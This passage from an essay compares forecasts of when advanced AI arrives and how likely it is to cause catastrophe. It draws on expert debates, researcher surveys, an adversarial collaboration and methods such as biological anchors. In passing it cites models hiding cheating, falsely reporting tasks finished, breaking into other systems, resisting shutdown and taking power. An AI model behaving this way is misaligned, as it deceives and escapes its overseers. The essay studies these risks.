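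The reasoning has changed less than the dates. Kokotajlo set it out in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Erdil hosted by Patel (2026). He thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research and are slightly more likely than not to do it in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, even with the same chips. AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly, and AI would overtake the best human experts. Since nobody has solved alignment, people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. When Patel described him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he expects a loss of control, and only if the companies don't slow down.

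He had explained to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, why losing control of AI would matter so much. If a handful of companies each run a million copies of their few best AIs, about ten minds decide almost everything, and nobody currently knows how to specify what those minds value.

Whether automated research leads to an explosion depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company's AI systems double the efficiency of its software in twelve months. If the improved systems manage the next doubling in six months, the one after in three, and so on, the whole series fits inside two years, unless something else runs out first. If each doubling instead takes a fifth longer than the last because the easy ideas have gone, progress slows and there is no explosion, even if AI is doing all the research.

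Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasters have overestimated what AI systems can already do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the longest tasks that AI completes reliably in real work at OpenAI and Google, measured by how long they would take a person. These tasks are much shorter than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests imply. The length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts projected. Naam thinks this is because test designers need tasks a computer can grade as right or wrong, and real research is messier.

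Defenders of an early explosion can reply that AI doesn't have to finish long projects alone to speed up a laboratory, and that Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where the evidence of a speed-up is strongest. Anthropic's data was less useful to him because it is less detailed than what OpenAI has released. I still give his evidence considerable weight because it concerns real research, which the AIs would have to automate.

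### The alarm of November 2026

Most of that month's alarm began with METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

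The next day Ajeya Cotra (2026) published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra judged that it already had. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

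On 10 November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down much. The term means roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

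This was a large change to make so quickly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The group takes METR's report to imply a speedup of that size, and concluded that the model had been too slow. But so large a mismatch could also mean that the measurement is off, especially when its range runs from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues had published in a hurry, warned of possible errors in their modelling, and couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the old model had failed. Their extrapolations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

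The three prominent warnings published within two weeks overlap heavily, so they amount to fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecast, and Cotra's post is a commentary on the same report. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave Cotra feedback on her post. Christiano had other reasons too, including the Hugging Face attack and a surge of mathematical results from AI in October. He thinks a similar surge could happen in machine learning. If METR's estimate turned out to be far too high, a large part of the November alarm would lose its basis.

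Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones, complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence.

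### Slower timelines and optimism about alignment

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett accept that AI will eventually do nearly all work, but they expect this to take longer and don't expect the AIs to turn against people.

Erdil's forecasts have moved much earlier. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he and Besiroglu put AGI about three decades away. By November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation. The two milestones may not be identical, but the change is still large. The group was also never unanimous. When Erdil and Barnett compared their timelines on an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil defended the later dates.

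Their case for slower timelines starts from the point that intelligence alone isn't enough to get things done. Robots still struggle with physical tasks that a child can manage, and much of science and engineering involves waiting for experiments. Progress in AI also needs ever more chips. On this view, a laboratory of brilliant AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips and data would soon be limited by that supply. Erdil told Patel that his main difference from both Kokotajlo and Christiano is how likely he thinks a "software-only singularity" is, in which better AIs get so much more out of the same chips that each advance leads to another. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

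Erdil's 10–20% is about the chance of rolling a particular number on a die, so his 2040 median doesn't mean he is relaxed about the near future. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, that nobody has an adequate plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. They disagree about pausing now, which Erdil thinks is too early. He also expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

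Their optimism about alignment rests on a separate argument, and Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose give its fullest technical version in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They point out that researchers can inspect and alter every number inside an AI system and rerun an experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. They also reject the comparison with evolution, because evolution shaped genes, which influence a mind only indirectly, while training directly adjusts the parts of a network that produce its behaviour. Since human writing is full of human values, they expect a model to learn these early, before it can deceive anyone. They put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%.

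But people can see every number without understanding what the numbers do. Christiano's examples of models that learn to hide their cheating also suggest that adjusting models directly doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. Optimists reply that many current failures come from limited ability and that better models will make fewer of them. For example, a model that wrongly reports a task as finished may just be bad at judging its own work. That seems right for some failures, but it doesn't explain agents that broke into another company's systems, because breaking in took a lot of ability.

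Patel says the remaining disagreement is about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Someone who thinks niceness comes from what models learn will expect it to last as they become more capable. But if models are nice only while people can catch and correct bad behaviour, the niceness may end when people no longer can. Nobody has yet observed an AI that people couldn't correct, so a 1% chance of doom and near-certainty of it both look too confident to me.

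### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The last is the slowest. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff around it. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

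Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that people can keep control of AI by limiting the power they give it. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people have always become more powerful by using technology. A company that gives an AI system access to its bank accounts has chosen to hand over power, and the company can limit that access, monitor the system, or require a person's approval. They expect much of human work to become this kind of supervision. They worry more about accidents, misuse and concentrated power than about an AI takeover, and they decline to put a probability on extinction.

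Narayanan debated Kokotajlo in June 2025 on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* podcast. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion begins inside a few companies that already use their own AI as fast as they can. It doesn't depend on customers, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms doesn't protect anyone from it.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs and gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2034. From that point, he gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than ten years to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it will take less than four years to become obviously smarter than the top geniuses in most fields. So he thinks AI will probably become superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading. He grants that spreading is hard and that personal computers took about 20 years. But AI has spread faster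 so far, and an AGI could do the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire. He expects delay mainly because of regulation, though he points out that it has held back Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an AI in a data centre could be smarter than everyone without having power outside it. According to Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told *The Guardian* that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027*, and that real-world inertia will delay complete social change. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. He argues that any system solves some problems better than others and can know only what it learns by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that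 each generation of AI has been better than the last at nearly everything, and cites a study in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI test scores. This is a good answer to the claim that "smarter" means nothing when applied to AI, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, which Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow progress depends on.

### Where the positions part

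The table places the five positions by date and danger.

| Position | Date | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by default (Yudkowsky, Soares) | None given | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Reducible risk (Christiano, November 2026) | About 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down | About 10% for takeover within a year; about 50% eventually at full speed |
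| Near explosion (Kokotajlo, November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Probable loss of control unless companies slow down substantially |
| Slower and optimistic (Erdil, November 2026; Pope and Belrose, 2023) | Median of 2040 for full automation (Erdil) | About 1% for takeover (Pope and Belrose) |
| Normal technology (Narayanan, Kapoor, 2025) | Transformation over decades | Takeover unlikely; no number given |

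Any two positions usually differ mainly on one premise. Each position in the table below is named after someone who holds it.

| Premise | Accepts it | Doubts or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from weaker AIs carry over to the first one that could take over | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
| The explosion will probably start by about 2027 | Kokotajlo | Yudkowsky (gives no date) |
| Training gives AIs goals that are alien to people | Yudkowsky | Barnett |
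| Enough intelligence is enough to seize power | Yudkowsky | Narayanan |
| Full automation of AI research is more likely than not in 2027 | Kokotajlo | Christiano (a matter of degree) |
| Better software alone can keep accelerating progress | Christiano | Erdil |
| AIs could take power that nobody meant to give them | Christiano | Narayanan |
| A software-only singularity is more likely than not by 2029 | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
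| AI research can race ahead of the slow world outside the laboratory | Kokotajlo | Narayanan |
| AI will eventually replace nearly all human work | Barnett | Narayanan |

Christiano and Kokotajlo now agree more closely than any other pair. Both think superintelligence could come within about a year, expect serious trouble if companies don't slow down, and want them to slow down. Christiano has changed his dates much more than his theory of what could go wrong. Mowshowitz remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

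People from the two sides that look furthest apart, Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, published a joint statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people shouldn't let AI control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should watch for one. They still disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is coming soon.

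## How wide is the disagreement, and why does it survive debate?

The forecasters in the previous section are well known partly because of their forecasts, so their forecasts don't show how widely researchers in general disagree. Surveys are a better guide. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish machine-learning papers.

### Half of them said less than 10%

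AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%.

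The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51% gave an answer of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean was 18.2%. The 49% who answered below 10% averaged less than 10%, so the others must have averaged at least 26%.

A median of 10% is only the middle answer, so it doesn't show whether most people answered close to 10%. If everyone who said more than 10% had said 99% instead, the median would still be 10%. A policy designed for a 10% risk may look reckless to the quarter of respondents who gave 25% or more, and excessive to someone who gave 0.1%.

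The respondents also split almost evenly on which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after the events of 2026, but a different sample or question wording could also explain the change.

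### The question changes the answer

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it will be possible to automate every occupation. In the 2024 survey, the year with a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later. AI Impacts doesn't know why it is 56 years later, though it thinks differences in definition and phrasing contribute. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported a gap, with 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations.

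Survey forecasts also depend on smaller choices about wording and analysis. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), people gave later dates when they were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps involve judgement, so the final date partly reflects the analysts' choices.

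Estimates of danger vary in the same way. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The numbers are higher when disaster is defined more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with catastrophes defined to include financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. But when another study asked AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. These answers are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

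### Choosing whom to ask

AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. This could matter a good deal, because *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found in 25 interviews that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. The choice of conference can also affect a survey's results. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that every forecast differed significantly by conference. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner.

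The low response rate is a separate problem, because people who ignore a survey about the future of AI may hold different views from those who answer it. In 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the group. The questions are similar but not identical.

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
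|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
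| 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | Median 0.12% |

The Harvard audience answered before the event began, so the speakers hadn't persuaded them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes their high estimates partly to the kind of people who attend such events. A journalist could truthfully report that informed people put the risk at about 0.1%, 10%, or 25%.

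Choosing individuals makes it even easier to get a desired number. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there and at OpenAI, put it at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Irving gave no time frame, while a 70% estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI covered only three years and assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

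Some experts give no number. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it. A median includes only numerical estimates, so it leaves out the third group even if they are right.

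### Eight weeks of argument

If researchers disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's reasons, a long and careful discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the eleven "concerned" participants, all of them specialists. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

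The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even the concerned group's change was only partly due to debate. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments. However, the institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and undecided people might have changed their minds much more.

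The definition of catastrophe also made the gap look larger. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that was permanent but left people alive and fairly prosperous would count as severe disempowerment in AI Impacts' surveys but not as an existential catastrophe here.

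The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which counted extinction, a 50% fall in population, or average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics' figure is 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100, but both the deadline and the list of outcomes had changed, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. Many sceptics expect AI to become powerful and possibly do great harm, but they think this will take longer and that killing everyone would be hard.

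### What would change their minds?

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They wanted questions that would mostly be settled by 2030, because waiting until 2100 to learn who was right is impractical. The best crux for two people is the one whose answer is expected to bring their views closest together.

Suppose Cleo is worried about AI and Dev isn't. They consider whether, by 2030, testers will find an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

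| | Cleo | Dev | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find such an AI | 40% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find one | 23% | 5.5% | 17.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 18% | 0.5% | 17.5 points |

Each person's numbers are consistent. Cleo's 20%, for example, is 40% of 23 plus 60% of 18. Either result would leave a gap of 17.5 points, so she and Dev should expect this crux to close 1.5 of the 19 points between them, or about 8%. If the two results left different gaps, they would average the gaps, weighted by the probability of each result.

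The gap shrinks only because Cleo and Dev expect different results. If the testers find such an AI, Dev is more surprised and his estimate rises more, whereas Cleo's falls more if they don't. If the two had agreed on the chance of a positive result, the gap couldn't have shrunk on average, because a consistent forecaster's possible rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. A good crux therefore has to be something people disagree about now, and it also has to matter a lot for the long-run question.

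One of the best cruxes the institute found was the very similar question of whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a comparable group would find these abilities in an AI before 2030. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Individuals expected their own estimates to move more than this. For at least half of each group, the answer to some question would be at least 5–10% as informative as learning from an oracle whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For example, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% might see a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to about 6%, and a four-in-five chance of one that would raise it to about 30%. But a result that moves one person a long way may move someone in the other group in the same direction, and then the gap between them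 barely changes.

The participants therefore agreed more about the next few years than about what would follow. Superforecasters don't consistently expect slower near-term progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

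### Facts, forecasts and values

The collaboration involved only 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger body of argument, almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast's guests come from both sides and discuss AI for hours.

Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third combined their work. The models sorted the premises into current or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, values, and definitions. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and found conflicting conclusions in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. For each of these pairs, they looked for "root" disputes, which would remain even if all the others were resolved.

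Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he expects good AI systems to defend people against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure. LeCun's evidence that people found countermeasures to past technologies doesn't settle the disagreement, because in those cases people had time to recover from their mistakes.

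The table compares what guests talked about with what they disagreed about at root. Definitions make up the rest of each column.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests disagreed mostly about what will happen and why. They disagreed about values less often than you would expect from how often values came up. Values and definitions seemed to matter more, though, in arguments about whether an AI companion can replace a human one.

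These percentages look more precise than they are. The models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, so the thousands of pairs reuse the same arguments. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. A larger worry is that speakers often don't state their values. The models filled in missing premises, but they could have missed a conflict or invented one. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but this is much better evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately than that they later sorted the disputes correctly. One podcaster also chose all the guests, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them.

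The finding matches that of the adversarial collaboration, which also traced most of the disagreement to forecasts and causes. Neither study provides much evidence about the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, where values probably matter more.

### Why the gap survives

Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about forecasts and causes, yet eight weeks of argument changed little. One reason is timing. Most of the disputed events would happen after 2030, and the evidence that would settle the disagreement may come too late to be useful. But timing doesn't explain why the two groups' estimates were so different to begin with. The participants' own reasoning suggests that they had different priors, the beliefs people hold before they consider the evidence at hand.

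The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when people drove many large mammals to extinction. Accepting both observations doesn't settle which is the better comparison for AI.

With priors this different, shared evidence can widen the gap. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. The first person's estimate rises to 77% and the second's to 1%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

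The groups also differed in how far they trusted long arguments. Concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting. Differences over individual steps compound. Someone who gives each of five steps a 95% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, believes the conclusion with 77% confidence, while someone who gives each step 60% ends up at 8%. If the first person persuades the second to raise one step to 95%, the 8% rises only to 12%. A debate can therefore resolve a disagreement about one step and barely change the disagreement about the conclusion.

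Different burdens of proof are another plausible cause, although the evidence for this comes mostly from public arguments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, described how many things would have to go right for an AI to design and build a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI could make its own life forms in an automated laboratory. His argument about extinction doesn't depend on that route, so showing it to be impractical would barely change his estimate, which critics reasonably find frustrating.

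Where people place the burden of proof explains their disagreements about policy better than it explains their disagreements about probability. Many sceptics in the collaboration considered their own estimates worryingly high, and some thought a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for similar responses. A person can believe catastrophe is unlikely and still want AI companies to prove their systems are safe.

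Social sorting, which Bristow and colleagues warn about, may also keep the camps apart. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks the participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence. Listening to people whose judgement you trust is sensible for this reason, but it is hard to tell from conformity because both make friends change their minds together. It can also delay a change of mind if everyone waits for someone else in the group to go first.

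## How are the forecasts made, and where do the forecaster's choices enter?

Two people with very different priors could still agree on a forecast if they accepted the same way of calculating it, and researchers have proposed several. Some researchers estimate how much computing power advanced AI needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. Others split a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities, extend a trend in what AI systems can already do, or ask a panel of experts. These methods make a forecast easier to argue with, because a critic can point to the number that looks wrong. But people still have to choose the numbers, and a modest change to one often moves the answer by years.

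### Biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher there, when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She developed her answer, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), from discussions with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, but stressed that the conclusions were her own and the report was a work in progress. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten of the dispute that followed.

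Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck. The attraction, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, is that people can measure computation, whereas nobody can directly measure how close AI is to transforming the world. But nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI either, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

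- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years.
- The evolution anchor is the computation that all our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ operations.
- The short-horizon anchor is the cost of training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, if it finds out within seconds or minutes whether it did well.
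- The medium-horizon anchor is the cost of training a similar network if feedback takes hours or days.
- The long-horizon anchor is the cost if feedback takes weeks or years.
- The genome anchor is the cost of training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, again with slow feedback.

The raw figures for evolution and for a single lifetime differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on how far the forecaster trusts each anchor. Cotra gave 30% of the weight to the medium horizon, 20% to the short one, 15% to the long one, 10% each to evolution and the genome, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. She chose these weights by judgment, not experiment, and another careful person could have chosen quite different ones.

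The forecaster then projects how much computation training will require, which falls as researchers find more efficient methods, and how much a company can afford, which rises as chips get cheaper and investors put in more money. Transformative AI becomes likely around the time a company can afford the computation required.

As a simplified example, suppose that in 2020 training a transformative AI would take ten million times more computation than anyone can afford, a gap of seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose also that the requirement halves every three years (a fall of 0.1 orders a year) and affordable computation doubles every year (a rise of 0.3 orders). The gap then shrinks by 0.4 orders a year and closes after 17.5 years, in 2037. If spending grows fast enough that affordable computation instead rises about fivefold a year (0.7 orders), the gap closes in under nine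 years, in 2028.

Replacing the short horizon with the medium one also delays the forecast date by 7.5 years at the slower rate, because feedback that takes a thousand times longer needs roughly a thousand times more computation. To estimate how quickly the computation requirement would fall, Cotra relied mainly on work by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, who reimplemented six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed for the same accuracy had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with the requirement halving every two to three years. Using 16 months instead of three years in the simplified case would make the date about four years earlier.

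#### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the whole approach. It begins with an imaginary conversation set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared computers with brains and projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers work so differently that the number of operations a brain performs isn't necessarily a guide to how many a computer needs. The number a computer needs also depends on what researchers know. A new idea could cut it a thousandfold in a year, and nobody can predict from chip prices when that idea will come. He also mentions an old joke that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away, which is close to Cotra's median of 32 years.

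Rohin Shah defended the method by arguing that it doesn't need AI to work like a brain. Cotra used the brain as a rough guide to how large a network would have to be if people trained it with existing methods, and she lowered the requirement over time to allow for better ones. Karnofsky made a related defence in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method was still useful for setting limits on the date. He argued that if the present approach would be affordable by some year, AI probably wouldn't arrive much later, and an unexpected breakthrough would only make it come sooner.

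This is a good reason to doubt people who are sure that transformative AI is more than a century away. It is a weaker defence of the 2052 median, which is the number people remember, because a rough upper limit isn't a best guess. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's objection must find another way to estimate the date. Yudkowsky himself offered few numbers, apart from an even-odds bet on 2030 that Alexander describes as not totally serious.

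Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made a correction that both sides could accept. The simplified case assumes that progress continues at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until the gap closes, but AI systems that are nearly transformative could already do a good deal of research on chips and training methods. Suppose they double the pace after the first four of the seven orders. The first four still take ten years, but the last three take only 3.75, so the total drops from 17.5 years to 13.75. Davidson's 2023 model contains a much more detailed version of this feedback, which shortens the whole wait and especially the final stage.

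Epoch AI built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which uses newer data and replaces biology with the measured relationship between computation and performance. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings give a median of 2036, sixteen years before Cotra's original median. Those settings extend historical trends and don't represent what Epoch AI's staff believe overall. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because she had come to think automating AI research would be enough.

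Alexander revisited the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits it with predicting the AI boom and thinks its assumptions have mostly held up against its early critics, but he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. A forecaster can evidently identify what drives progress and still be off by decades because a few growth rates were wrong.

### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

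Biological anchors are a way to forecast dates. The best-known calculation of the danger comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was also at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split one kind of catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks, and can afford to | 65% |
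| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks worth using | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
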